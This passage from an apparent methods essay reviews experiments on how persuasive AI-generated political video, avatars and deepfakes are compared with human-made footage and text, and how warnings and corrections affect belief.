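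Utah Valley University's *Study Finds AI-Generated Videos Influence Voters as Effectively as Authentic Political Content* (2026) announced a study that found deepfakes "just as effective as authentic videos" at shaping opinion. This general claim rests on very few videos. According to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*, 632 people each saw one of four videos about an invented ballot measure, one real and one fake on each side. If we use the values of $\tau$ and $s$ above and assume respondents were split evenly, the estimated difference between the two fakes and the two real videos has a standard error of 2.3 points. A 95 per cent interval would extend about 4.6 points either way, so fakes could be considerably more or less persuasive than real footage.

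Generated clips cost far less to add than human-made films. At MAGI-2's price, 80 more 15-second clips cost 600 yuan (less than 100 US dollars), while Hewitt and colleagues put the cost of producing one campaign advertisement at $15,000. But when the numbers of videos differ, each source has its own $\tau^2/k$ term, so extra generated clips can't make up for having few human-made films. With 100 generated clips, five human-made films and 1,000 respondents for each source, the standard error is 1.1 points, which is larger than with 20 videos from each source. A tester can borrow existing films, but would then be comparing videos made to different briefs.

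In a persuasion test, it is usually better to show each person only one clip, because the first may already have persuaded them before they see a second. Showing each person many videos would require fewer respondents, and this is common in studies where people simply rate pictures. *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* notes that such studies may need more than 100 stimuli to detect smaller effects, and that long sessions tire people.

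The researcher should report every video's result as well as the average, since one unusual clip can make a whole generator look more persuasive than it is. Simonsohn (2025) recommends graphs for this in *Stimulus Plots*. Such graphs tend to exaggerate the differences between clips. Suppose each of 20 clips has 50 viewers, responses to a clip have a standard deviation of 15 points, and the clips' true effects have a standard deviation of 2. Chance adds 15²/50 = 4.5 to the true variance of 4, so the clip averages will have a standard deviation of about 2.9 points, and the top clip probably ranks first partly by luck. Subtracting the chance variance from the observed variance gives an estimate of the true variance, $\tau^2$.

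### What human-made political video achieves

Anyone planning a survey experiment needs to know how large an effect to expect. The best evidence comes from American campaign advertising, where effects are small.

Coppock and colleagues ran the same survey experiment in 29 weeks between March and November 2016. Each time, 1,000 or 2,000 Americans watched either one or two current presidential advertisements or the car insurance placebo, then rated the candidates and stated how they would vote. They tested 49 advertisements in 59 comparisons, with 34,000 participants in all. The average advertisement moved opinion of its target by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, or about 1.2 per cent of the scale's range. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, with a standard error of the same size, so the true average could be zero. Coppock and colleagues estimated the spread of true effects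 on the vote at 2 percentage points, the figure used for $\tau$ above, but they couldn't rule out that all the advertisements worked equally well.

Hewitt and colleagues had far more data because campaigns had paid for it. They analysed 146 experiments that the company Swayable ran for 51 Democratic and left-leaning campaigns in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 video advertisements and about half a million respondents. The archive includes every test that met their criteria, so campaigns could not leave out the unsuccessful ones. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to vote for a candidate, and the researchers rescaled these ratings to 100 points.

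| Elections | Average effect (95% interval) | Spread of true effects, τ |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.3 (1.6 to 2.9) | 1.4 |
| 2020, below the presidency | 1.2 (0.9 to 1.5) | 0.5 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 (0.7 to 1.0) | 0.3 |

(*Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects the first spread, which the article's text gives as 1.5.) On average the spread is about half the size of the effect, so one advertisement is commonly 50% more persuasive than another. Almost no visible feature predicted which advertisements were more persuasive. Research assistants coded tone, emotion, messenger, production value and other features, and in 38 of 39 checks the sign or statistical significance of the result changed from one set of elections to the next. In the one exception, "pushier" advertisements improved candidates' ratings in both sets of 2020 races, but not their votes, and the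 raters agreed poorly on which advertisements were pushy.

These numbers help in judging whether a result is plausible. If a generated clip moves a presidential vote by 2 points in a survey, its effect is more than twice that of the average professional advertisement, and a claim of 10 points should prompt a search for a mistake. The numbers apply less well to the flood wall, because Hewitt and colleagues left out advertisements about issues, and residents may hold weaker views on a wall than on Donald Trump. Campaigns also chose which films to send for testing, while unselected clips from a generator include weak ones, so $\tau$ may well be larger for generated video.

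Measuring uplift requires large samples when effects are small. Suppose human-made advertisements have an effect of 1.2 points and generated ones 1.8, an uplift of 0.6. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting that uplift, the standard error must be about 0.6/2.8, or 0.21. With $\tau$ = 0.5 and $s$ = 15, a test needs about 21,500 respondents per source if it uses 20 videos per source, or about 11,000 if it uses 100. A result of "no difference" between AI and human video from a study with a few hundred people per group is therefore almost no evidence for or against an uplift of this size.

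### Changing one feature at a time

Generators also make it easier to find out which part of a video persuades viewers. At its best, a generator can move a speech from an office to a kitchen and keep the same performance, which would change slightly if a film crew reshot the speech.

*Should Candidates Campaign Like Influencers?* (Sui, 2026) tests a popular piece of campaign advice. Strategists urge candidates to film themselves informally and talk to viewers like friends, on the theory that this builds a parasocial bond, the closeness that audiences feel to a media figure they have never met. Sui first examined 16,572 Instagram videos from the accounts of 200 candidates for American state legislatures. Informal visuals were common and predicted more engagement, while friendly speech was rare. But candidates who film informally may also differ in age, district or charm, so these videos can't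 isolate the effect of the style.

In two pre-registered experiments, Sui then generated videos that varied the visual style and the relational script while keeping the candidate's face, voice and message the same. Neither change made viewers feel closer to the candidate, and both made the candidate seem less competent. A campaign that judged its videos by engagement would have drawn the opposite conclusion. Because the experiments only compare styles of generated video, they don't measure how persuasive AI video is compared with no message or with a human-made film.

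With this kind of design, it is hard to be sure that everything else stayed fixed. A new background can bring new lighting, and a friendlier script can bring a younger-sounding delivery. *Causal Inference with Video Features as Treatments* (2026) points out that features of video tend to occur together, and that changing one moment while leaving the rest unchanged can produce an implausible sequence. A calm voice over a flooded high street might unsettle viewers because it doesn't fit the scene. One safeguard is to show the clips to a separate group beforehand and ask about features that were supposed to stay the same, such as the speaker's age or how real the scene looks.

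*AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments* (Ben-Michael and Branson, 2026) describes a trade-off between controlling what the videos show and testing a wider range of them. In one experiment it discusses, four professionally made videos of a crime varied the race of the victim and the attacker while keeping much else, such as the location, fixed. This control helps to isolate the effect of race, but the result depends on four videos of one staged crime. Generating many videos with and without the feature being studied covers a wider range, but the two groups then also differ in whatever tends to accompany that feature.

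Suppose 70 per cent of generated flood clips with a child in them are set at night, against 30 per cent of those without. If a child adds 1 point of support and darkness adds 2, the raw difference between the two sets is 1 + 2 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 1.8 points, nearly double the effect of the child. To correct this, Ben-Michael and Branson convert each clip into a list of numbers describing its content, then adjust how often respondents see each clip. If both sets show night scenes half the time, the difference falls to 1 point. The adjustment aims to make the two sets alike, though it can do so only for features the numbers capture. It also aims to make the mix of clips resemble the videos the researcher wants to draw conclusions about, without straying too far from what the generator naturally produces.

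Simonsohn goes further and argues that researchers should choose stimuli to rule out rival explanations, without trying to make them representative. This is convincing for a question such as how including a child changes the effect of a flood clip, but it is the wrong rule for measuring how persuasive a generator's output is. If the model tends to set its floods at night, and night makes them frightening, then darkness is part of what makes its clips persuasive. Balancing day and night scenes would remove that effect, and the result would no longer describe the clips the model usually produces.

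### Attention, forced viewing and guessing the purpose

Online respondents are paid, often poorly, and some click through videos without watching. An attention check is a question that identifies these people. Swayable put one before the video, and Hewitt and colleagues excluded those who failed, which is safe because the video can't have influenced the answer. Excluding people who fail a check after the video is risky, because a dull clip will lose more viewers than a gripping one and the groups will no longer be comparable. A later question can still show whether respondents noticed what they were shown. *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), Science Advances 6(36)* reports that when Coppock and colleagues asked people what they had seen, 2 to 4 per cent of the placebo groups reported a campaign advertisement, compared with 91 to 96 per cent of the other groups.

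Participants who quit a survey cause the same problem as those the researcher excludes. On average, 42 per cent of the people who started Coppock and colleagues' surveys did not finish. The researchers found no sign that which video people saw affected who quit, and they weighted the remaining sample to resemble the country. In the 2018 Swayable data, people who saw the placebo were more likely to answer "no opinion" about a candidate, probably because they had never heard of the person. Dropping those answers, as the researchers did, can shift every estimated effect in a study. A test of generated video should record everyone from assignment onward, including people whose clip failed to load.

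Paid respondents sit through clips that they would scroll past on a phone, so a survey measures the effect of watching a clip. The effect of the clip appearing in someone's feed will be smaller. In their simulations of real campaigns, Hewitt and colleagues took survey effects to be about 100 times as large as those in the field. They also assumed that all advertisements' effects shrink in the same proportion, and knew of no study that had tested this. That assumption seems less safe when one of the sources being compared is AI, because an artificial look might make people scroll on, or a strange image might make them stop. A partial remedy is to give some respondents a skip button and include those who skip in the average. If 30 per cent watch and move by 2 points while the rest don't move, the effect of offering the clip is 0.6 points.

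Finally, respondents may guess the purpose of the study. Someone who rates the flood wall, watches a video in favour of it and rates it again will almost certainly realise that the study is testing the video's influence. They may then raise their rating to please the researcher, or refuse to change it out of irritation. The placebo group doesn't get the same hint, so this can distort the persuasive effect. It distorts uplift less, because viewers of the generated clip and of the human-made film can make the same guess. Researchers can ask for the first rating several days earlier or place it among questions on parking and libraries. They can also omit the first rating for a random part of the sample and see whether the effect changes.

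Viewers who spot an error in a generated video, such as a hand with six fingers, can tell that the study is about AI, and they may then answer as critics of AI instead of as voters. Researchers will want to know which viewers noticed. But asking "Did AI make this?" would suggest the idea to the rest, so that question has to come after all the questions that measure persuasion.

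## What pictures and footage add to a message

If the flood clip raises support for the wall by 2 points, and a short post that makes the same claims and describes the same scene raises it by 1.5, the pictures and sound add half a point. People who worry about AI video usually assume that the pictures and sound add a lot.

### Five ways a picture might persuade

Footage may persuade better than text partly because it looks like evidence. People tend to trust what resembles the world they see around them, a mental shortcut that communication researchers call the realism heuristic. A resident who reads that the river could reach the shop windows has to take the writer's word for it, while one who watches it happen may feel like a witness. If the clip works this way, viewers should be more convinced than readers that the flood could happen, and this belief should raise their support for the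 wall. The explanation fails if either belief or support doesn't rise. The advantage may shrink as people learn what generators can do. *Seeing Is Not Believing* (Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues, 2026) reports that realistic AI videos disrupt people's confidence in authentic ones.

Footage can also frighten or anger people, who may then adjust their opinions to fit the feeling. This explanation would be less plausible if a clip reliably frightened viewers without changing their view of the wall, or if a calmer version with the same facts persuaded them just as well.

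Or the clip may simply get people to look at a message they would otherwise have scrolled past. If so, it should persuade more people than the post when they are free to ignore both, but have little or no advantage when a survey makes them pay attention. If as many people stop to look at the post as at the clip, attention can't explain the difference. Pictures may even draw attention away from the argument. *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) describes an experiment in which a recorded editorial persuaded people less when its language was concrete than when it was abstract, possibly because the vivid details distracted them.

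If the clip persuades by being more memorable, its advantage over the post should hold up or grow over time, because a striking image may still come to mind on the day of the vote, when the wording of the post has faded. If viewers remember the clip better after a week than readers remember the post, but are no more favourable to the wall, better memory hasn't made the clip more persuasive.

The last explanation is that pictures make a claim easier to take in, and that people mistake this ease for truth. *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) cites earlier findings that legible text, good audio and even a photograph that proves nothing about the statement beside it affect how credible people find information. It adds that researchers have barely studied this effect in video. A direct test would blur the picture or muffle the sound without removing any information. If people struggled to follow the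 worse version but believed it just as much, ease of processing would not explain their belief. *A Meta-analysis of Visual Marketing Communication* (Li, Lee and Blasco-Arcas, 2025) combined 883 results from 176 studies and found that ease of processing statistically accounted for the whole benefit of well-structured visuals. Complex visuals were harder to process but aroused more feeling, and these two effects worked against each other.

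The elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, describes when people weigh a message carefully. People who are able and motivated to think about it respond mainly to the quality of its arguments (the central route). Others rely more on cues, such as an attractive speaker or a professional look (the peripheral route). Pictures may influence people by either route, because a flood clip can be an argument to someone studying the water level and a cue to someone half-watching. Blondé and Girandola also describe an experiment in which vivid information had more influence only when participants were told to think about it. The model can explain this result, but it could explain the opposite result just as easily, so a researcher who wants to test it has to say beforehand which role the picture will play.

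Blondé and Girandola pooled 43 experiments, with 7,575 participants, that compared vivid messages with duller ones. Vividness improved attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations and intentions by 0.39. On the flood-wall scale, where answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, 0.31 would be about 9 points. This probably far overestimates what pictures add, because the vivid messages included personal stories and concrete wording as well as pictures, and the analysis compared the most vivid version in each experiment with the least vivid. The analysis also left out studies that reported a non-significant result without the figures needed to calculate an effect, which tends to push the average up. Blondé and Girandola mention two earlier experiments in which vividness raised people's ratings of how persuasive a message was but did not change their attitudes any further.

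### Video against its own transcript

A fairer comparison gives readers the same content as viewers. *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) reports two such experiments with 7,609 Americans in total, the first using 48 political advertisements and the second using 24 widely viewed YouTube clips about COVID-19. Respondents were each assigned three or four messages on different subjects. For each message, they were randomly assigned to watch the clip, read a transcript or receive nothing. The transcript contained every spoken word and described the important visuals.

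The researchers asked separately about belief and attitude. After a clip of Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, they asked how strongly respondents believed that Sanders had called for free tuition at public colleges, and whether respondents agreed that tuition should be free. The table gives the average differences in standard deviations, with 95 per cent intervals.

| Comparison | Political advertisements | COVID-19 clips |
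|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event happened: video minus text | 0.26 (0.23 to 0.30) | 0.28 (0.23 to 0.33) |
| Attitude: video minus text | 0.08 (0.05 to 0.11) | 0.11 (0.07 to 0.16) |
| Attitude: text minus no message | 0.07 (0.04 to 0.11) | 0.14 (0.08 to 0.20) |
| Willingness to share: video minus text | 0.08 (0.05 to 0.10) | 0.08 (0.03 to 0.12) |

Video's advantage was about three times as large for belief as for attitude. Among the 72 individual clips, the largest estimated advantage for attitude was smaller than the smallest one for belief. Footage evidently helped convince people that Sanders had made the claim, but it did much less to convince them that he was right.

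This counts against the idea that video persuades by serving as evidence, though less so for a flood clip than for a speech. Someone can be certain that a senator said something and still think it foolish. But if the river can reach the high street, that is a reason to build the wall, so a gain in belief might produce a larger gain in support than it would for a speech. Wittenberg and colleagues did not report results separately for clips of this kind.

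The advantage of video that the title calls "minimal" is small compared with popular fears about video, but not compared with what political messages usually achieve. Adding the two attitude rows shows that video moved attitudes by about 0.15 standard deviations in the first experiment and about 0.25 in the second, compared with no message. Roughly half of that effect came from sound and pictures rather than the transcript. On the flood-wall scale, an advantage of 0.08 is 2.4 points. That is slightly more than the entire effect of the average campaign advertisement in any of the elections that Hewitt and colleagues analysed, although those advertisements were about candidates and not issues.

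However, people rarely campaign with transcripts. Wittenberg and colleagues point out that a news article or opinion piece might be more persuasive than a flat description of a video. If so, their experiments overstate the advantage of video over text. A well-written post is therefore a better comparison than a transcript for measuring uplift.

### Strong feelings, unchanged opinions

Comparing a video with its transcript can't separate the effect of the pictures from the effects of the voice and editing. Ciccarone (2025), in *An Image is Worth 40.38 Words*, separated them by recombining Fox News and MSNBC reports on a court hearing about a Texas immigration law. Ciccarone removed the channels' branding, re-recorded both narrations with an AI voice generator, and paired each narration with each channel's immigration footage. Each of the 3,430 participants watched one of the four combinations,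 in a version lasting about 30 seconds or two minutes.

Fox's pictures left viewers with more fear, anger and disgust than MSNBC's did, by 0.19 standard deviations in the short version and 0.12 in the long one. They did not detectably change opinions on immigration policy, with estimates of 0.01 in the short version (95 per cent interval −0.05 to 0.06) and −0.04 in the long one (−0.09 to 0.02). Fox's narration had no clear effect on emotion. It made opinions more restrictive in the long version, by 0.07 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.13), but not in the short one.

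These null results make a large effect of the pictures unlikely, but one the size of an ordinary campaign advertisement's is still possible. The upper limit of 0.06 standard deviations is 1.8 points on the flood-wall scale. The experiment also compared two channels' footage of immigration, so it would show no difference if both sets of pictures moved opinion equally in the same direction. All the footage concerned one event, and a different story might have produced a different result.

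The results for behaviour were different. Participants could promise part of a $25 lottery prize to a charity that helps immigrants. In the short version, Fox's pictures made them less likely to do so, by 0.09 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.18). In the long version, the estimate was in the opposite direction and could be due to chance. Ciccarone concludes that images act quickly through emotion, while words act slowly through argument. The evidence for the claim about speed is weaker than for the claim about emotion, because the difference between 0.19 and 0.12 is only about as large as its standard error.

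Music gives a similar result. *Soundtracking Policy* (2026) tested background music on social media videos about homelessness and arrests by the American immigration agency ICE. Music strengthened emotional responses and made videos seem more credible, depending on the issue, but did not change support for any policy.

So people can feel more strongly without changing their opinions. This counts against the emotional route, but only for the opinions these experiments measured. Americans have already heard a great deal about immigration, and a local flood risk may leave more room for change. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) found across earlier studies that stories raised people's sense of risk more when they came as video. Those studies differ in many ways besides format, so the finding is a reason to run the flood experiment but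 can't be used to predict its result.

### AI video and AI stills

The experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues and by Ciccarone used no AI-generated footage. *Let's Get Reel* did test AI-generated video, in a preregistered experiment on foreign policy, alongside long text with AI images, plain long text, and a short written vignette of the kind researchers in this field normally use. The AI video's effects on emotions and opinions were indistinguishable from those of plain long text and marginally weaker than those of long text with AI images.

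All three long formats outperformed the short vignette on every measure except attentiveness. A researcher who had compared only the AI video with the usual vignette would have found the AI video clearly more effective, even though several paragraphs of plain text would have done as well.

The study's abstract ranks the formats without giving effect sizes, so formats described as "indistinguishable" could still differ considerably. With 200 viewers per format and no adjustment for earlier answers, the 95 per cent interval for the difference between two formats would extend about 0.2 standard deviations either way. A measured difference of zero would then be compatible with a true difference twice the advantage that Wittenberg and colleagues found for attitudes. Narrowing the interval to 0.1 either way would take about 770 viewers per format, even before allowing for differences between AI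 videos.

Hameleers and van der Meer (2026), in *Beyond textual disinformation*, showed 982 Americans disinformation about the disappearance of flight MH370 and the Russian invasion of Ukraine. It came as text, with an AI-generated still, or with real footage taken out of context. People found all three formats equally credible for MH370, but for Ukraine they found the real footage more credible than text or stills.

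The MH370 result doesn't rule out an effect of format. Even if the researchers had divided all 982 people equally among the three formats, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between any two would have extended about 0.15 standard deviations either way. The actual groups were smaller because some participants saw fact-checks or accurate stories instead. Credibility and attitude are also different outcomes, and Wittenberg and colleagues found that video affects credibility much more than attitude.

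The Ukraine experiment compared real video with AI-generated stills. It did not test AI video, and it cannot show whether people preferred authentic material or moving material. Hameleers and van der Meer also collected their data in December 2023, so the stills reflect what generators could do three years ago. The result shows that a dishonest campaigner may not need a generator. Old footage of a real flood in another town might work just as well, and a test of uplift should include it among the alternatives.

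### Talking faces and voices

An AI system can also speak to people live, through a synthetic voice or an animated face. Unlike a written leaflet, such an avatar has a face and voice, and it also replies. Replying makes a large difference by itself. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that a text conversation was 41 per cent more persuasive than a fixed AI-written message for one OpenAI model (about 3 percentage points) and 52 per cent more for another (about 3.6 points). To learn what the face and voice add, researchers therefore have to compare the avatar with a text chatbot. OpenAI's test of GPT-4o's voice compared it with a human voice, so it did not show what a voice adds to text.

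In *Future You* (Albrecht, Yin and colleagues, 2025), 92 people each had a conversation of about seven minutes. Most talked to an AI version of themselves aged by 30 years, presented as a text chatbot, a clone of their own voice or a talking avatar. A control group talked to a neutral voice. Compared with that group, text strengthened people's sense of connection to their future self by 0.60 points, voice by 0.76 and the avatar by 0.74. The formats did not differ significantly, and the paper describes the benefits as independent of modality.

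Groups of 23 people are too small to support that conclusion. The standard errors of the three estimates were between 0.20 and 0.24, and a comparison of any two groups would be about as precise, which puts the interval for the avatar's 0.14-point advantage over text at roughly −0.3 to 0.6. The avatar might have been half as effective as text or twice as effective. The text and voice groups also saw a still portrait of their aged face, so the experiment tested what animation and speech add to a picture. Feeling close to one's future self also differs from accepting someone else's argument.

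A larger experiment did find an advantage for avatars, on one measure. In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) assigned 576 Americans to discuss sustainability with one of four speaking avatars or a text chatbot, or to have no conversation. The avatars were a beluga whale, likenesses of Greta Thunberg and Emma Watson, and an ordinary, unnamed woman. Participants made four hypothetical choices before and four after, each between two products at the same price, one of which had less packaging.

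Comparing the unnamed woman with the text chatbot best isolates the effect of a face and voice, because the two had parallel instructions and the same facts. The whale, for instance, talked about its melting home, so its results also reflect a different message. People who talked to the woman chose 0.40 more low-packaging products out of four than people who used the chatbot (0.10 to 0.67). Their environmental attitudes were 0.11 points higher on a seven-point scale (−0.08 to 0.29), which is consistent with a modest gain or none. No group differed detectably from people who had no conversation in how much they would donate or how willing they were to share climate information.

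The chatbot had no detectable effect on product choices (0.00, interval −0.28 to 0.28), so the avatar outperformed an alternative that may not have been persuading anyone. It is also unclear which part of the avatar helped. Participants saw a face, heard a voice and spoke instead of typing, and speaking may have let them cover more ground in the same five minutes. A voice-only group would have separated some of these effects. Hackenburg and colleagues give one reason for caution about live video. In an experiment they cite, adding skilled, nonjudgmental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive.

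About two months later, 287 participants returned. Only the whale's group then chose significantly more low-packaging products than the people who had no conversation, by 0.66 (0.22 to 1.10). Some people in the whale's group had talked to it a second time in between, so this does not show how long the effect of one conversation lasts. With about 50 people left in each group, the follow-up may have been too small to detect effects from the other avatars.

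The ordinary avatar changed choices without clearly changing attitudes, and other research on AI conversation suggests that this is not unusual. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type and found no correlation between how much each changed attitudes and how much it changed behaviour. Supplying information helped to change attitudes but not behaviour. If pictures and voices persuade by some means other than information, a test that measures only attitudes could miss most of their effect.

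### Who chooses to watch

Nearly all these experiments gave people no choice of format. In Wittenberg and colleagues' advertisement experiment, 7,982 people agreed to take part, but only 4,629 passed a check that they could and would watch a video with sound. Wittenberg and colleagues warn that if video attracts more attention on social media, its effect there could be much larger than in their comparison.

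More viewers would mean more total persuasion, but two formats could also attract equally many people and differ in which people they attract. Suppose half the town follows local politics, and either version of the flood message moves that half by 1 point and the other half by 3. In a survey that requires everyone to read or watch, both versions have an average effect of 2 points, so the footage appears to add nothing.

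Now suppose people are free to ignore both. The post attracts 40 per cent of those who follow politics and none of the others, while the clip attracts 20 per cent of each half. Both reach 20 per cent of the town. If the people who stop respond like the rest of their half, the town-wide effects are

$$\text{post: } 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 1 = 0.2 \qquad\qquad \text{clip: } 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 3 = 0.4$$

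The clip does twice as much for the campaign, even though its effect on each viewer and its number of views are the same. It can also do less if it mostly entertains people who already want the wall.

How long people watch also matters. The narration in Ciccarone's experiment changed opinions only in the two-minute version. If most viewers leave a clip after 30 seconds, they never hear the words that would have persuaded them.

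A survey can partly account for people choosing what they view. The researcher first shows everyone a mock feed containing the opening frame of the clip, the headline of the post and some unrelated items, and records what each person selects. A random half of the sample then see what they selected. The researcher assigns the other half to the clip, the post or an unrelated item, regardless of what they selected. Results from the assigned half show how each format affects people who picked the clip, people who picked the post and people who picked neither. Results from the half who saw their selection show how many people are in each group, and whether getting what they selected changes how they respond.

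## Fabricated footage of real people and events

The clip of the flooded high street shows something that could happen. Suppose opponents of the wall answer it with a clip of a conversation that never took place, in which the mayor, in her office and in her own voice, tells a developer that the engineers made up the flood forecast. This clip is a deepfake, which is footage that AI has created or altered to show people saying or doing things they never said or did.

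Support for the wall is still worth measuring, but it would miss many of the clip's possible effects. The clip might also convince viewers that a camera recorded the scene, persuade them that the forecast is a fraud, or lower their opinion of the mayor. Each of these changes may persist or reverse if the council then proves that the clip is fake. A resident who spots the fake at once may still come away thinking that the mayor is shifty, while someone who believes every word may think no worse of her because they have disliked her for years.

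### Disbelieved clips that still do damage

Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (*Beyond Credibility*, 2025) asked the same people about several of these outcomes. Each of 802 Austrians saw one of four Facebook posts about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The first paired a real interview about Christian values with an accurate caption. The other three had a caption claiming that she welcomed only Christian refugees from Ukraine. One kept the real clip, one spliced in her voice from other interviews, and one was a deepfake that matched her lips to a voice imitator. The table gives average ratings from 1 to 7.

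| Post | Credibility of the post | Belief that she favours Christian refugees | Her integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real clip, accurate caption | 3.78 | 3.47 | 4.06 |
| Real clip, false caption | 3.36 | 3.87 | 3.85 |
| Spliced audio, false caption | 3.28 | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Deepfake, false caption | 2.37 | 4.01 | 3.54 |

The deepfake scored badly on credibility, but its viewers still believed the false claim more than people who saw the accurate post did, by 0.54 points (95 per cent interval 0.05 to 1.04), and rated von der Leyen's integrity 0.52 points lower (0.06 to 0.98). The credibility score averaged ratings of "factually correct" and "authentic", so a low score could reflect doubts about the footage, the claim or both.

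It is less clear that the forged video itself raised belief. The false caption above an unaltered clip raised belief by 0.40 points, which was not distinguishable from zero or from the deepfake's effect. All four groups also averaged close to the middle of the scale, so the fakes may have left people unsure about von der Leyen's views instead of convincing them. A test of the mayor clip should therefore include the same accusation in writing. Researchers in Ireland made this kind of comparison by presenting invented stories about politicians as audio, video or text. They also measured false memory by asking whether participants remembered the event. According to PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, the deepfakes may have worked no better than the text.

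Michael Hameleers and three colleagues followed people for longer in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). Petrova (2026) describes the experiment in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*. In 2021 the researchers questioned more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands three times within a week. Participants watched either a real political speech or a fake one. In the American fake, Representative Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol. In the Dutch fake, Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, seemed to give an extreme speech against immigration.

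Viewers in both countries found the fakes much less believable than the genuine addresses, but still thought worse of the politicians afterwards. Supporters' ratings fell most, partly because opponents' ratings were already low. The Pelosi clip did not make Americans more favourable to the riot. Seeing it twice hurt her reputation further without making the speech more believable. A fact-check straight after the video reduced belief in it but did not repair the politician's reputation. Advice beforehand on spotting false news had almost no effect. Most of the damage to the politicians' reputations had faded by the end of the week.

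This clip would not have helped a campaign that wanted Americans to excuse the riot, but it might have helped one that wanted to hurt Pelosi just before a vote. How much it would have helped is harder to judge. A genuine address can improve a politician's reputation, so the difference between the two groups may overstate how much the fake damaged Pelosi's.

When most viewers doubt a clip, the average opinion of its target can fall even if none of the doubters change their opinion. Suppose 80 of 100 residents dismiss the mayor clip and don't change their view of her, while the other 20 believe it and lower their ratings by 15 points. The average falls by 3 points, entirely because of the believers. To learn whether a clip does damage even when it is disbelieved, researchers have to analyze the disbelievers' ratings separately.

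### Warnings and corrections

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested warnings about deepfakes in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. In the second of three experiments, 275 Americans watched a one-minute video of John Carter, a fictional local official, apparently caught on a hidden camera admitting to a bribe. Some saw an actor's real performance, and others saw a version with another actor's face swapped in. Before the video, they read a general warning that deepfakes exist, a specific warning that this video was one, or nothing. For a comparison group, noise from a slot machine drowned out the confession. Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty and whether the video was a deepfake, from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning "impossible to say".

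| Video and warning | Is he guilty? | Is it a deepfake? |
|---|---|---|
| Confession drowned out | −0.29 | 0.00 |
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 | 0.27 |
| Deepfake, general warning | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 0.62 | 1.88 |
| Real, no warning | 2.18 | 0.33 |
| Real, general warning | 1.49 | −0.18 |
| Real, specific (false) warning | 1.29 | 0.97 |

Without a warning, the deepfake raised the guilt rating by 2.43 points. With the specific warning, it raised the rating by 0.91 points, or 37 per cent as much. The general warning worked nearly as well, although it did not make people any more likely to think the video was fake. It also made people less sure of Carter's guilt when the confession was real, which is a drawback if the footage matters. Each group had only 34 to 48 people, so these figures are rough.

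Forty-seven people who saw the deepfake after one of the warnings said they thought it was fake, but they still rated Carter's guilt at 0.43. That is 0.72 points above the comparison group, a difference just distinguishable from chance. This suggests that knowing a clip is fake doesn't fully protect people from it, although people who recognized the fake may differ from other viewers in other ways. A larger problem is that Carter doesn't exist, so participants may have treated his confession as part of the plot, as they would in a film. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

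Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, found the same pattern in two experiments with 1,250 British participants each. In a deepfake video, a witness accused a fictional politician of a hit-and-run. A specific warning reduced the accusation's effect but didn't eliminate it, and neither did a voiceover that mentioned the witness's fraud convictions. Both together cut the effect by only about half. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people dislike gaps in a story, and rejecting the deepfake would have left the hit-and-run without a suspect. If so, a written accusation might remain just as persuasive after a warning. The experiments can't show whether video is harder to discount than text, because the comparison group read a briefing that blamed nobody.

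Corrections usually arrive after people have seen the material. Guo, Zhong and Hu tested corrections on still images in *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* in November 2025. They showed 212 Americans 20 AI-generated images with false headlines and 20 real photographs with true ones, on subjects such as animals and natural disasters. Participants rated how realistic each image was and how strongly it supported its headline, then rated their belief in the headline from 0 to 10. Each extra point for realism was associated with 0.36 points more belief in a false headline, and each extra point for how strongly the image supported the headline with 0.29 points more.

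After the researchers labelled every headline true or false, average belief in the false ones fell from 4.14 to 2.13. The correction seemed to work equally well for convincing and unconvincing images, and people remembered it equally well a week later.

The first result is a correlation. No image was tested at different levels of realism, so the realistic images may have shown more plausible events. The drop after correction also makes the correction look more effective than it was, because Guo and colleagues told participants to answer "based on the information they received" and showed the headlines again without the pictures. This tests whether people took in the correction more than whether the picture still influenced them. The question a week later was about memory of the correction, so the experiment doesn't show whether belief returned.

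A separate group of 150 people, who did not rate the images beforehand, believed the false headlines slightly more, at 4.41. Asking people to inspect a picture may therefore weaken the effect the researcher wants to measure. This is another reason to wait until the end to ask whether the mayor clip looks real.

### When "no difference" means equal

The Utah Valley study by Amacher, Banner and colleagues from June 2026, *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security*, used four videos about an invented ballot measure. It found no significant difference in opinion change between people who watched a real video and people who watched a deepfake, which seems to show that fabricated footage persuades as well as real footage. KSL quoted Banner as saying that this "shows just how successful deepfake disinformation operations could be".

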